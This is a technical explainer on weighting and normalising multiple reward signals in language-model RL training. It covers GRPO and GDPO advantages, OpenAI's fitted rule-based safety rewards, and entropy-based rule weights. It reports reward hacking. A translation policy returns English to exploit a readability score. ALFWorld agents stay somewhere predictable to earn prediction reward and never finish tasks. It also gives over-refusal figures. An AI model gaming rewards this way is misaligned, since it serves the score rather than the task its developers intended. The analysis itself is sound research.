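If the noise is random, a developer can estimate the lowest achievable loss by having some answers labelled twice, and measure progress towards that minimum instead of towards zero. A faulty check with a loss of 0.62 would have covered about seven-eighths of the possible distance from 0.69 to 0.61, so GradNorm would no longer treat it as slow. This adjustment doesn't help with bias. GradNorm would reduce the weight of a predictable judge that rewards length, but it would also reduce the weight of an accurate check that is easy to learn.

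Training speed is therefore a poor measure of a signal's importance. It is safer to set α to 0, so that these methods correct only for scale, and then multiply each target norm by a priority that the developer has chosen, much as Li and colleagues did with their policy gradients. The developer can test those priorities on held-out human labels. The developer should still cap the weights, because a signal with a near-zero gradient would otherwise receive an enormous weight.

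## Putting separate reward scores on a common scale

When each signal has its own scorer and the policy trains on the total score, a developer can correct differences in scale without measuring gradients. The scores are available before the update, so rescaling them takes only a line or two of code. Small choices in that code matter a good deal, most of all whether it rescales the scores before or after adding them.

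### What each transform keeps

Suppose a reward model scores four answers to one prompt at 0, 1, 2 and 9. Four common transforms change these scores as follows:

| Transform | The four scores become | Keeps | Discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max: subtract the lowest score, divide by the range | 0, 0.11, 0.22, 1 | Relative sizes of the gaps | Zero point and unit |
| Rank, spread from 0 to 1 | 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 | Order | Sizes of the gaps |
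| Z-score: subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation | −0.85, −0.57, −0.28, 1.70 | Relative sizes of the gaps | Zero point and unit |
| Log-sigmoid, with a reference score of 2 | −2.13, −1.31, −0.69, about 0 | Order, and much of the gaps below the reference | Most of the gaps above it |

Min-max scaling and z-scores both shift and stretch the scores, so one extreme score can squeeze the others together. If the best answer had scored 90, the other three would lie within about 0.05 of one another under either method. Only z-scores give every signal the same standard deviation, which determines how much each signal influences the advantages. Min-max scaling also works badly when a developer uses the ends of the judge's official scale as the minimum and maximum. If a judge only gives 6, 7 or 8 on a scale from 1 to 10, its ratings cover 22% of the range from 0 to 1.

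Converting scores to ranks removes the effect of extreme values. But it also treats a lead of 0.01 points the same as a lead of seven points, which is a poor tradeoff when the judge's scores are noisy.

The log-sigmoid transform works differently. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, for reward models trained with the preference loss. It replaces a score r with

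log σ(r − reference),

where the reference is the score of an acceptable answer to the same prompt. Gaps between such scores are log-odds, so the result is the logarithm of the probability that the answer beats the reference. Adding the results for helpfulness and harmlessness gives the logarithm of the two probabilities' product. If the two judgements are independent, that product is the probability that the answer is acceptable on both counts.

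For example, suppose one answer has a 90% chance of being helpful enough and a 10% chance of being harmless enough, while another has a 50% chance of each. Relative to the references, the first answer's raw scores are 2.2 and −2.2 and the second's are 0 and 0, so both sum to 0. The products of the probabilities are 9% and 25%, so the log-sigmoid sum ranks the second answer higher, because a great strength in one quality can no longer make up for a serious weakness in the other.

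The transform needs a sensible reference score for every prompt, because preference-trained scores have no fixed zero. It also doesn't equalise the signals' spreads. It is almost linear far below the reference, so a harmlessness model whose scores vary widely still has more influence there than a helpfulness model whose scores vary little.

### Adding first or normalising first

The advantage formula from DeepSeek-R1 belongs to a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), where a group is the set of answers sampled for one prompt. Developers with several rewards usually add them and then apply the formula to the total. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how much each reward then matters. With a large group, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is

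(σᵢ² + sum of reward i's covariances with the other rewards) / (σᵢ × σ_total),

where σᵢ is the reward's standard deviation and σ_total is that of the sum. For uncorrelated rewards this is just σᵢ / σ_total, so the reward with the widest spread leads. Dividing the total by its own standard deviation afterwards doesn't help, because it shrinks every contribution by the same factor.

One method normalises each reward within the group of responses and then adds the results. If the K rewards are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, or about 0.71 for two rewards. Correlated rewards still have a disproportionate influence on the advantage, as with the two AI judges in the earlier example that both favoured long answers.

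Ichihara and colleagues first compared adding rewards before normalising with normalising before adding, on an artificial problem with 50 options and three rewards. Each reward measured the same underlying value, with noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1 respectively. They also subtracted a tenth of the first reward from the second to create a conflict. When they added first, the policy improved slowly or not at all on the second and third rewards. When they normalised first, it improved on all three. The reward with the widest spread was by far the least informative, since only about 1% of its variance came from real differences between options. Normalising reduced its influence to roughly that of the others, but a developer who knew the noise levels would have given it almost no weight.

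In a more realistic experiment, the researchers trained small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, using one automatic score for translation quality and another for readability. Readability varied more from answer to answer. When Llama-3.2-3B was trained on the raw sum of the two scores, its readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its quality score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example it returned a simple English sentence instead of Japanese, which the readability formula scored at 0.99. Normalising each score before adding them gave 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for quality. GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, preferred the raw-sum model's translations to the untrained model's in 35.6% of cases, and the normalised model's in 68.8%. The two methods ranked in the same order for two other base models.

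A stricter reward would have prevented much of this damage. On Chinese translation, the Llama model trained on the raw sum of rewards failed to produce Chinese 68.7% of the time. Adding a heavy penalty for output in the wrong language cut that to 1.2% and raised the win rate over the untrained model from 33.2% to 71.5%. Normalising the rewards before summing them gave a win rate of 71.7% without the penalty and 74.0% with it. Normalising had mostly kept the model from earning reward for output in the wrong language, so it added only 2.5 points once the penalty was in place.

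In one experiment, normalising the rewards before adding them left the model's scores almost unchanged by training. Ichihara and colleagues paired a reward model that favours long answers with a reward for matching a reference length. Adding the rewards before normalising raised Qwen's reward-model score from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. Normalising first gave scores of 5.51 and 0.44. The researchers consider this correct when both rewards matter equally, but a developer might have wanted some of the improvement in the reward-model score.

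### GDPO and the tool-calling experiment

*GDPO*, from researchers at NVIDIA, also normalises before adding, then makes a further adjustment. For each reward rᵢ,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean of rᵢ) / group standard deviation of rᵢ

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ

final advantage = (A − batch mean of A) / (batch standard deviation of A + ε).

The batch contains every answer to every prompt in one training step. The last line keeps the advantages from growing as a developer adds rewards. Some training runs failed to converge without it.

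The paper's main argument is about lost information rather than scale. Suppose a policy writes two answers in each of two groups, and two rules each give 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The first answer fails both rules in each group. The second passes one rule in the first group and both in the second, so the totals are 0 and 1 in the first group and 0 and 2 in the second. Adding the scores before normalising them gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in both groups, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. Normalising each rule's scores before adding them gives −0.71 and 0.71 in the first group but −1.41 and 1.41 in the second, so training reinforces an answer that passes both rules more strongly than one that passes only one.

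The advantage of separate normalisation is smaller than a second example in the paper suggests. Two of three answers pass only the first rule and the third passes only the second, so every total is 1 and adding the scores before normalising gives each answer zero. Normalising each rule's scores separately also gives each answer zero if the rules have equal weights, because the two sets of normalised scores are exact opposites. The paper presents this as a case where separate normalisation preserves the difference between the answers, but it does so only if the weights are unequal.

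In the tool-calling experiment, a model had to reason inside one set of tags, then call the right software tools with the right parameters. A format rule gave 0 or 1. A correctness rule compared the calls with a reference and gave between −3 and 3, so its range was six times as wide. The team trained small Qwen2.5 models for 100 steps on 4,000 examples, with four answers to each. They then tested the models on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard and averaged five runs:

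| Model and method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, untrained | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| Add first, then normalise | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| Add first, subtract the mean only | 29.3% | 0% |
| Normalise first | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters, untrained | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| Add first, then normalise | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| Normalise first | 40.9% | 82.2% |

Normalising first helped both models modestly. The 0% result came from the version that skipped the division by the standard deviation. It learned which tools to call but never learned the required format, which the researchers attribute to unstable training.

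A difference in scale between prompts may explain it better. Both add-first versions give format the same influence relative to correctness within any one prompt, but they differ in how much each prompt counts. If four answers are equally correct but only two have the right format, their advantages are ±0.5 before dividing by the standard deviation. If two score 3 for correctness, two score −3, and all have the same format, the advantages are ±3. The division makes the advantages the same size for both prompts, which raises the influence of prompts where only format varies. This helped here because the small difference was real.

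### Rare failures and amplified noise

The same amplification causes trouble when the small difference is a mistake. If one of n answers fails a rule and the others pass, the failing answer's z-score is −√(n − 1), or −2.65 for 8 answers and −9.95 for 100. (These figures use a standard deviation that divides by n. Dividing by n − 1, as in GDPO's two-answer example, gives −2.47 and −9.90.) If every answer passes, the rule adds nothing.

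A large penalty for a failed check can be good when the failure is a genuine safety violation. But a check that wrongly fails 2% of good answers will do so at least once on about 15% of prompts with 8 answers each. On most of those prompts, only one answer will wrongly fail, and its penalty will be far larger than a typical difference on any other signal.

The penalty for a failure also depends on how many of the other answers fail. With 8 answers, the gap between a pass and a fail is 3.0 standard deviations if one answer fails, 2.0 if four fail, and 3.0 again if seven fail. If one answer in 100 fails, the gap is 10 standard deviations. So a developer who samples more answers for each prompt can increase the penalty for a lone violation relative to helpfulness without changing the safety policy.

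Normalising scores within each prompt can also amplify noise. Suppose an AI judge's ratings contain noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the real quality of the answers to a prompt has a standard deviation of 2, about 94% of the variance in the ratings reflects real differences in quality, but if the answers are equally good, all of it is noise. After normalisation, both sets of ratings have a standard deviation of 1, so the pure noise influences the policy as much as the informative ratings do.

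Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, give a bound that shows what normalisation takes away. They consider advantages from which training subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. The gradient from the rewards on one prompt then satisfies

length of gradient ≤ standard deviation of the rewards × C,

where C depends on how strongly the answers' probabilities respond to the parameters. Prompts on which the rewards barely differ can therefore barely move the policy. If training divides by the standard deviation, the first factor becomes 1 and that protection disappears.

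They also sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance and measured the gradients in each. Gradients from the rewards grew with the variance, while those from regularisation (penalties that hold the policy near its starting point or keep its answers varied) stayed about the same. The paper is inconsistent about the reward gradient in the group with the least variance, describing it as nearly vanishing in one place and as substantial but with almost no useful signal in another. Their remedy is to drop the prompts with the least reward variance from each update. With several raw rewards, however, the one with the widest spread would largely determine which prompts remain, so a developer should apply the filter to each reward separately.

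Another option is to use a fixed scale. In *Plan-R1*, Tang, Kan and colleagues (2025) trained a planner for self-driving cars and found that nearly 80% of its groups of sampled routes contained no safety violation. Rewards in those groups differed mainly on things like comfort. Normalising within each group made these small differences count as much as the difference between a crash and a safe route. The researchers still subtracted the group mean but divided by the same constant for every group, so that groups with violations produced larger gradients.

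This is compatible with the tool-calling result, where a version with no division never learned the format. Tang and colleagues wanted the reward differences that were already largest to count most, whereas the format rule in the tool-calling experiment had the narrower range. Dividing each signal by its own constant could serve both purposes. In the noisy-judge example, dividing every group's ratings by 2 would leave the meaningful ones with a standard deviation of about 1 and the meaningless ones with 0.25. For a pass-or-fail rule, a constant would keep the difference between passing and failing the same in every group.

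Ichihara and colleagues tested a similar method, normalising each reward with a mean and standard deviation measured once on older translation data. This prevented the collapse into easy but wrong translations almost as well as normalising within groups, and they conclude that having a reasonable scale matters more than where it comes from. But the constants can go out of date. Training was unstable on translation data with different statistics, and the spread of rewards will change as the policy improves.

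### How normalisation can cancel a coefficient

A developer who distrusts a reward will often give it a small coefficient. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, shows how normalisation can remove that safeguard. Wang trained language-model agents in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, where finishing the task earned 10 points and failing earned 0. At each step the agent also predicted features of what it would see next, and a program checked the prediction. Any change in accuracy from one step to the next earned a reward with a coefficient λ of 0.1. Over an episode these rewards could total at most 0.1 points, a hundredth of the reward for success.

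Early in training, all the attempts at a task often failed. The task reward was then the same for every attempt, and the remaining differences came mostly from predictions. Writing s for an attempt's total change in accuracy, its advantage was

Subtracting a reward score's mean and dividing by its standard deviation removes the effect of the score's original scale. If a score s is multiplied by a positive constant λ, the constant cancels: (λs − λ × mean of s) / (λ × standard deviation of s) = (s − mean of s) / standard deviation of s.

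The λ cancels, so the agent was under as much pressure to predict well as it would have been with a coefficient a hundred times as large. (There was also a small penalty for invalid actions, so the cancellation is exact only where differences in prediction outweigh it.)

An agent can most easily predict its next observation by staying somewhere predictable. The agents did this, and they predicted perfectly but never succeeded. With coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the largest advantages were between about 7 and 9, and the success rate ended at 1% or less. The advantages could get this large because the software normalised over every step of every attempt, up to 200 scores at once. Normalising over a group of four scores could not have produced a value above 1.5.

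Removing the division by the standard deviation restored success to 51.6%, against 49.5% for agents trained with no prediction reward. But the prediction reward had added nothing useful, because agents trained with neither the prediction reward nor the division reached 52.6%. When Wang replaced the predictions with random numbers of the same spread, which the agent could not influence, success fell to 23.4% but didn't collapse to zero. That drop directly measures the harm from amplified noise, and the comparison suggests that a signal does most damage when it is both amplified and easy to exploit.

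These runs added the rewards before normalising, so they aren't evidence against GDPO's order of normalising first. Normalising first does cancel any coefficient inside a reward, on every prompt, because multiplying all of a reward's scores by 0.1 doesn't change their z-scores. A weight applied after normalisation still takes effect, so if every attempt fails, a prediction reward with a weight of 0.1 contributes a tenth of its z-score. Wang also tried this. The agents no longer collapsed, but in the final evaluation they succeeded only 27.9% and 32.1% of the time, while the worst run without a prediction reward reached 40.7%.

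### Where normalising first has helped

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a self-published book, reports the clearest failure of separate normalisation. Verma trained a model to answer questions by searching, with separate rewards for correctness, grounding the answer in sources, cost, redundancy and the model's actions. Each reward was normalised separately in four variants of a method called GDPO, which is distinct from NVIDIA's method of the same name. None did better than an earlier version that summed the rewards and counted the other four only to the extent that the answer was correct.

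Verma's explanation is that the rewards were correlated, so their gradients partly cancelled. Positive correlation alone would instead make the rewards reinforce one another. Cancellation is plausible for cost, because an agent that searches more thoroughly also spends more. Dilution could account for the rest, since correctness contributes only a fifth of the variance in the total when five uncorrelated rewards have equal weight.

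| Setting | Result of normalising first | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, two automatic checks (*GDPO*) | Accuracy up 2.6 and 1.7 points over adding first | Two models, five runs each, with the same setup |
| Translation, two imperfect scores (Ichihara and colleagues) | Preferred to the untrained model in 68–89% of cases, against 33–66% for adding first | Three models and two languages, but an AI was the judge |
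| Household game, rare success plus a prediction reward (Wang) | No collapse, but worse than leaving the extra reward out | Two runs by an independent researcher |
| Search agent, five rewards (Verma) | Never better than a sum that depended on correctness | One practitioner and one task; one variant crashed, one ran out of memory, and some results are missing |

The successes are better supported than the failures. Verma's comparison also changed more than the normalisation, since the older version had a correctness condition and a different way of keeping the policy's answers varied. Normalising first also succeeded in Joarder and colleagues' small mathematics experiment, described earlier.

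But the successes come from settings that suit the method. In tool calling, both rewards were accurate checks, and a small difference in either was usually meaningful. In translation, the main problem was that the rewards differed in spread. In Wang's game, the second reward was easy to exploit and had no value of its own, so no scaling method could have made it worth including. A mix of human comparisons, AI ratings and rule checks has features of all these settings, and none of the four studies tested those three signals together.

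The GDPO experiments on mathematics rewarded models for correct answers and for staying within a length limit. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, normalising each reward before adding them gave higher accuracy than adding them first for all three models, by 2.3 to 6.3 points. All three were still less accurate than before training (56.9% against 63.7% for Qwen3-4B), though they gave far fewer overlong answers. Changing the reward weights didn't reliably control this trade-off, since moderately lowering the length reward's weight had little effect on how often answers exceeded the limit.

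### Equal spread as equal say

Moral philosophers have examined the same calculation for a different purpose. Someone who is unsure which of several moral theories is right may want to consider them all, but the theories' ratings of options are in different units. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*, argue that rescaling every theory to the same variance is the most plausible way to give each one "equal say". They prove that this method has two desirable properties that other statistical methods lack, but they also show that different starting assumptions would favour a different method.

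Suppose one rule fails 50 of 100 answers and another fails only one. Min-max scaling would make the gap between a pass and a fail 1 for both rules. Scaling each rule's scores to a variance of 1 would make the gap 2 for the first rule and about 10 for the second, because with only one failure the gap must be larger to produce the same variance. That larger gap may be justified for a rule against revealing private data, but it isn't for a rule against a rare punctuation error.

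The argument is meant for theories that have no common unit, but developers sometimes know how their reward scores should compare. The co-scientist researchers decided that breaking the format should lower the reward as much as failing the whole rubric, and converting the scores to z-scores would have discarded that decision.

Whether reward scores have equal influence also depends on which responses are used to measure their variance. GDPO measures variance separately for each prompt, so a harm score has as much influence on a request for a cake recipe, where differences in the score are probably noise, as on a request about explosives. Measuring variance across many prompts gives the harm score more influence on prompts whose responses vary more in harm, which is usually closer to the aim of a safety policy.

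Signals can also overlap, so that one quality counts several times. Jung, Rho and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Joint Audio-Video Generation*, used automatic scorers to choose the best of several generated video clips with sound. They first used two scorers, one for how well the video matched the prompt and one for how well the sound matched the picture. With one video model, this improved measures of fit to the prompt by 20.7% on average. Adding two more scorers related to sound cut that gain to 13.9% and slightly increased the gain on the match between sound and picture. The researchers suggest that the extra scorers gave too much weight to audio.

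Ichihara and colleagues consider equal weights reasonable when the objectives are equally important and the main problem is scale, but not when one reward concerns safety and another style, or when some reward models are more reliable than others. They suggest multiplying each normalised reward by a weight for its priority or reliability, and leave the choice of weights to future work. Normalising makes these weights easier to interpret. If the rewards are uncorrelated, a signal with a weight of 2 correlates twice as strongly with the total as one with a weight of 1. Leaving every weight at 1 gives an AI judge's ratings as much influence as the human comparisons they were supposed to approximate.

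## Fitting the weights of safety rules to a target ranking

A developer can set how much a rule counts against a helpfulness score by deciding which answers should outrank which, and then finding weights that produce that order. Giving every score the same spread doesn't determine these weights. For a request to write malware, a polite refusal should score above a judgmental one, and both should score above an answer that provides the malware. The fitting procedure calculates how many points of helpfulness a polite tone is worth, so the developer doesn't have to specify it.

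In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI started with a reward model trained on human comparisons of helpfulness, with no unsafe requests in the data. On safety-related prompts, OpenAI added a second score that a language model computed from written rules.

### From a written policy to yes-or-no questions

OpenAI's example policy assigns each request one of three response types. A request for malware should get a hard refusal, which is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A user who expresses a wish to self-harm should get a soft refusal, in which the model declines any request for methods but acknowledges the user's distress. The model should comply with everything else, including requests that only sound unsafe, such as one to classify a hateful text.

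Mu and colleagues broke the policy down into 21 propositions, which are true-or-false statements about an answer, such as that it contains a short apology or that it criticises the user's request. A grader model reads the prompt, the answer and a description of one proposition, and replies yes or no. The probability it gives to "yes" becomes a feature, a number between 0 and 1. The researchers found that language models answer narrow questions like these more accurately than they rate an answer against a whole policy.

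Written rules then sort combinations of propositions into five classes, from ideal to disallowed. The probabilities of the five classes are added as features, bringing the total to 20 for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for requests the model should answer.

The grader has to be a strong model. The researchers labelled 518 answers by hand and compared the grader's replies with their labels. Their largest model, similar in size to GPT-4, was right 93.6% of the time. A model trained with about 0.5% as much computation was right 74.8% of the time, and the smallest only 43.8%, which is worse than random guessing. The largest model's accuracy ranged from 82.9% on the question of whether an answer fully complies to 99.6% on threatening language. The researchers also used these answers to refine the grader's instructions, so accuracy on new answers may be somewhat lower.

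### How the fit works

Fitting the weights requires example answers whose order is known. Mu and colleagues produced these without having people rank them. For each of about 6,700 safety-related prompts, they had a model write four answers with specified traits. If the policy calls for a hard refusal, for instance, the four might be an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer with the disallowed content. Automatic filters, including the rule graders, checked that each answer had the intended traits, and the model tried again if it didn't.

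The total reward is a plain sum,

total = reward model score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N,

where each φ is a feature and each w is its weight. The reward model stays fixed, and only the weights change. For every pair of answers to the same prompt where one should outrank the other, the fit minimises the hinge loss

max(0, 1 + total of the worse answer − total of the better answer).

The hinge loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1, so the pair then stops pushing the weights up. The preference loss is still 0.31 at a lead of 1 and keeps falling as the lead grows.

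Suppose there are only two rules, one against disallowed content with a penalty d, and one against judgmental language with a penalty j. (Their weights are −d and −j.) The reward model gives three answers to a malware request these scores:

| Answer | Reward model score | Disallowed content | Judgmental | Total | Total with d = 4, j = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
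| Judgmental refusal | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 − j | 0 |
| Working malware | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 − d | −1 |

Without the rules, the malware ranks first because it is the most helpful answer. It ties with the polite refusal at d = 2, and the polite refusal leads by the required 1 once d reaches 3. But the judgmental refusal also has to rank between them. With j = 1.5, the polite refusal leads the judgmental one by 1, and the judgmental refusal leads the malware by 1 only when d reaches 4.

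The grader is rarely certain, so the features are seldom exactly 0 or 1. If it gives the malware a 90% probability of containing disallowed content and the polite refusal 10%, each unit of penalty separates the two by only 0.8. For the polite refusal to lead by 1, d must be 3.75 instead of 3. The fit therefore compensates for the grader's uncertainty as well as for the reward model's scale.

If another reward model gave the same three answers scores ten times as large (10, 15 and 30), the old penalties would make the totals 10, 13.5 and 26, and the malware answer would rank first again. Refitting gives d = 22 and j = 6, which restores the order. Adding a constant to all three scores would change nothing, just as it doesn't change the preference loss.

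A developer therefore has to refit the weights whenever the reward model or the normalisation changes, even if the policy stays the same. For example, if a developer fits the weights to raw scores and then standardises the reward model score and the rule score separately, as GDPO would, the fitted weights no longer give the intended balance between the two.

Fitting the weights doesn't fully remove the effect of scale, because the margin is always 1. With scores of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.3, refitting gives d = 2.2 and j = 1.05, which puts the totals 1 apart even though the reward model's scores differ by at most 0.2. The rules would then have far more influence over these answers than the reward model. A margin of 1 is moderate only if the reward model's scores typically differ by around 1 or more.

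Because there are so few weights, the fit takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per response type were enough for a low error rate. Mu and colleagues also added weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero, and chose the largest amount that didn't increase ranking errors on held-out prompts.

A developer can check the fitted weights before training any policy by counting how often a flawed answer outranks the ideal one on held-out prompts. With the largest grader, this happened in 0.3% of comparisons for hard refusals, 0.5% for soft refusals and 1.5% for requests the model should answer. With the smallest grader, the figures rose to 5%, 23% and 33%, with the largest increase on requests the model should answer.

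### Results against human safety data

Mu and colleagues trained three large models. The first learned only from helpfulness data. The second also learned from human safety data, for which experienced annotators rated four answers to each safety prompt from 1 to 7. An earlier version of this data had produced a model that refused everything, so the researchers corrected the data first. The third model used the helpfulness reward model plus the fitted rules.

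Members of the research team then judged the models' answers without knowing which model had written them. They used 353 prompts, of which 283 deserved an answer and 70 a refusal. The F1 score combines the two percentages in the table into a kind of average that falls sharply if either is low:

| Safety training | No disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1, judged by people | F1, judged by machine |
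|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness data only) | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 | 92.1 |
| Human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 | 91.1 |
| Fitted rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 | 94.4 |

The machine evaluation used separate prompts but the same propositions as the training reward, so it may share the reward's errors. Human judgements are better evidence, though their standard errors are 0.7 to 1.3 points. The rules' 5.4-point lead over human safety data is well outside that range, but their 1.3-point lead over no safety training is not.

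On 790 unsafe prompts from real users, the gap between training with rules and no safety training was much clearer. Three automatic measures found disallowed content in 14–31% of answers from the helpfulness-only model, 4–5% from the model trained with rules, and 0.2–1.2% from the model trained on human safety data.

F1 treats harmful answers and unnecessary refusals symmetrically. A developer who considers harmful answers much worse could reasonably prefer the model trained on human data, whatever its F1 score. The models trained with rules and those trained with human safety data had also first imitated different sets of ideal answers, so the difference in their results can't be attributed entirely to the fitted weights.

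A comparison with hand-set weights better isolates the effect of fitting. Using smaller policies, Mu and colleagues gave the five classes evenly spaced weights between −1 and 1, then multiplied these by 10 in a second run. The F1 scores were 93.1 and 92.9, against 94.1 for fitted weights, with standard errors of 0.8 or 0.9. The hand-set weights generally led to more over-refusal, though they could also make the model safer. The refusals differed far more in style. Only 2.9% had the prescribed form with the small weights, compared with 67.5% with the large ones and 76.7% with the fitted ones. The small weights were probably too small to outweigh how the reward model itself scored style. On this evidence, fitting is mostly useful because the developer doesn't have to guess the right order of magnitude for the weights.

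The rules also improved reward models that were already too cautious. Adding them to the reward model trained on human safety data reduced over-refusal by 16 percentage points. With a reward model trained on outdated safety data, they reduced it by 10 points and made the policy slightly safer. Both results again come from smaller policies. A fixed safety bonus would have made an over-cautious model worse, but fitted weights can reduce refusals as well as increase them because the target ranking includes safe requests, where an ideal answer must outrank a refusal.

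The outcome depends on the mix of training prompts as well as the weights. Changing the ratio of prompts that call for refusal to prompts that call for an answer moved the policy along the trade-off between safety and over-refusal. Soft refusals had poor style until the researchers included about four times as many prompts that call for them.

### Where a fitted ranking can fail

The fitted weights may misrank answers that don't resemble the examples. Mu and colleagues generated clear cases and discarded those that the graders didn't recognise, so the examples contain few borderline answers. During training, the policy may write a refusal that gives away half the recipe, and no example determines how it should rank. The policy also learns to write answers with higher reward model scores than any of the examples had. In the worked example, a harmful answer with a reward model score of 6 would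 total 2 and beat the polite refusal. A high enough reward model score can outweigh the rule score because the two are added, which is why some developers use gates and constraints instead.

The rules also depend on choosing the correct response type for each prompt. OpenAI automated this choice, and human labels disagreed with it on 15% of the prompts marked as safe to answer and 10% of those marked for hard refusal. On such prompts, even accurate graders and well-fitted weights will enforce the wrong ranking.

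The researchers warn that using a model instead of people for safety feedback could magnify the model's biases, and that subjective qualities, such as whether an essay is good, are harder to express as propositions. Their policy was a simplified example and their system dates from 2024. Developers' reports on newer systems include little detail about how they set such weights, so it's unclear how widely developers use this kind of fit now.

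### Reducing the weight of rules with scattered ratings

Other researchers have looked for weights that need no target ranking. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, had Llama3-70B rate about 70,000 pairs of answers from 0 to 1 on each of ten safety rules. People had already chosen the better answer in each pair. For each rule, the researchers calculated the entropy of its ratings,

H = −Σ p log p,

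where p is the share of answers that received each rating. Entropy is 0 if every answer gets the same rating, 0.69 if two ratings are equally common, and 2.4 if eleven are. Rules with higher entropy agreed less often with the human choices. Across the ten rules, the correlation between entropy and agreement was −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on the other.

ENCORE therefore gives each rule a weight proportional to e^(−H/2), scaled so that the weights add up to 1. This adjustment is mild, because if the judge uses eleven different ratings, the largest possible weight is only about 3.3 times the smallest.

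The team then trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model to predict the ten ratings and tested it on the safety tasks in RewardBench. Accuracy was 88.5% with the entropy weights, 85.5% with equal weights, and 86.0% with a small network trained to set the weights. About three-quarters of the gain over equal weights came from one group of 136 questions that a model should decline, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. On 250 safe requests containing alarming words, the model scored the helpful answer higher only 72.4% of the time, so it was still somewhat over-cautious.

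A second test, with a different starting model, is hard to interpret because the reported total doesn't match the task scores. The paper gives ENCORE a total of 83.1%, but the five task scores beside it average about 87.3%. *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same work, reports the same five scores, with a total of 87.3%, for a version that uses only five rules and the original starting model. One of the two rows is probably a copying error. Neither paper compares entropy weights with weights fitted to a target ranking. Both list OpenAI's rules among the equally weighted methods, although OpenAI fitted its weights.

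The paper's theoretical argument is weaker than its correlations. The paper correctly proves that if a rule doesn't rate better answers above worse ones, training the weights with the preference loss leaves that rule's weight near zero. But the proof then assumes that a rule with evenly spread ratings must be rating answers at random. A rule could rate every good answer between 0.6 and 1 and every bad one between 0 and 0.4, with the ratings spread evenly over both ranges. That rule would be perfectly accurate despite its high entropy.

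A rule can have low entropy without being good. One that rates every answer 1 has zero entropy and so gets the highest weight. According to the preprint, this is unlikely with a capable judge, and constant ratings may reflect justified confidence. A constant rating also can't change which answer wins. But entropy depends on the rating format too. The entropy of a pass-or-fail check can't exceed 0.69, so the check will tend to get more weight than an equally accurate judge who uses eleven ratings.

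Entropy weights don't equalise the influence of rules. If 1% of answers fail one rule and half fail another, the rules' entropies are 0.06 and 0.69, so the first rule gets about 1.4 times the weight of the second. But the first rule's scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, against 0.5 for the second, so over the whole dataset it has little more than a quarter of the second rule's influence.

A simpler explanation for the correlation is that scattered ratings might mean a rule is irrelevant to most prompts. The preprint singles out the rule that "the response should condemn violence" for its especially scattered ratings, but most conversations have nothing to do with violence, and the judge has no clear way to rate a recipe on this rule. If so, a lower weight everywhere would weaken the rule on the prompts where it matters most.

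### Choosing rules for each pair of answers

In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) avoid that problem by choosing rules separately for each pair of answers. They began with 400 rules written by GPT-4 and kept the 100 that overlapped least. Their method selects the five rules on which the two answers' ratings differ most, with a bonus for rules whose wording is close to the prompt. The answer with the higher average rating on those five rules becomes the preferred one.

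Rating every answer on 100 rules is expensive, so the researchers did it for 63,000 pairs and trained a 3-billion-parameter model, the Rule Adapter, to predict the five rules. They then used it to label just 1,000 new pairs and trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the result. The reward model started from Skywork-8B, an existing one. On RewardBench's safety tasks the outcomes were:

| Source of the 1,000 labels | Questions to decline (136) | Safe requests to answer (250) | All safety tasks |
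|---|---|---|---|
| No further training (Skywork-8B) | 77.2% | 96.4% | 92.7% |
| Five random rules for each pair | 79.9% | 95.4% | 93.3% |
| GPT-4's direct choice | 79.4% | 96.0% | 93.4% |
| All 100 rules | 81.6% | 95.6% | 93.9% |
| Five rules chosen by the Rule Adapter | 91.2% | 93.2% | 95.1% |

The total score was the highest on the benchmark's leaderboard in January 2025. But the improvement came from declining more questions, and the reward model became slightly worse at recognising requests that should be answered.

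Li and colleagues prove that choosing the rules with the largest rating differences gives the most information about the true preference. The proof assumes that a rule's verdict is more likely to be right when its ratings differ more, and that the rules' errors are independent. The conclusion follows almost directly from these assumptions. But a rule whose ratings have a wider spread will produce larger differences, so the method will choose it more often whether or not it is more accurate. Standardising each rule's ratings before comparing them would reduce this scale problem.

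### Extracting rules from preference data

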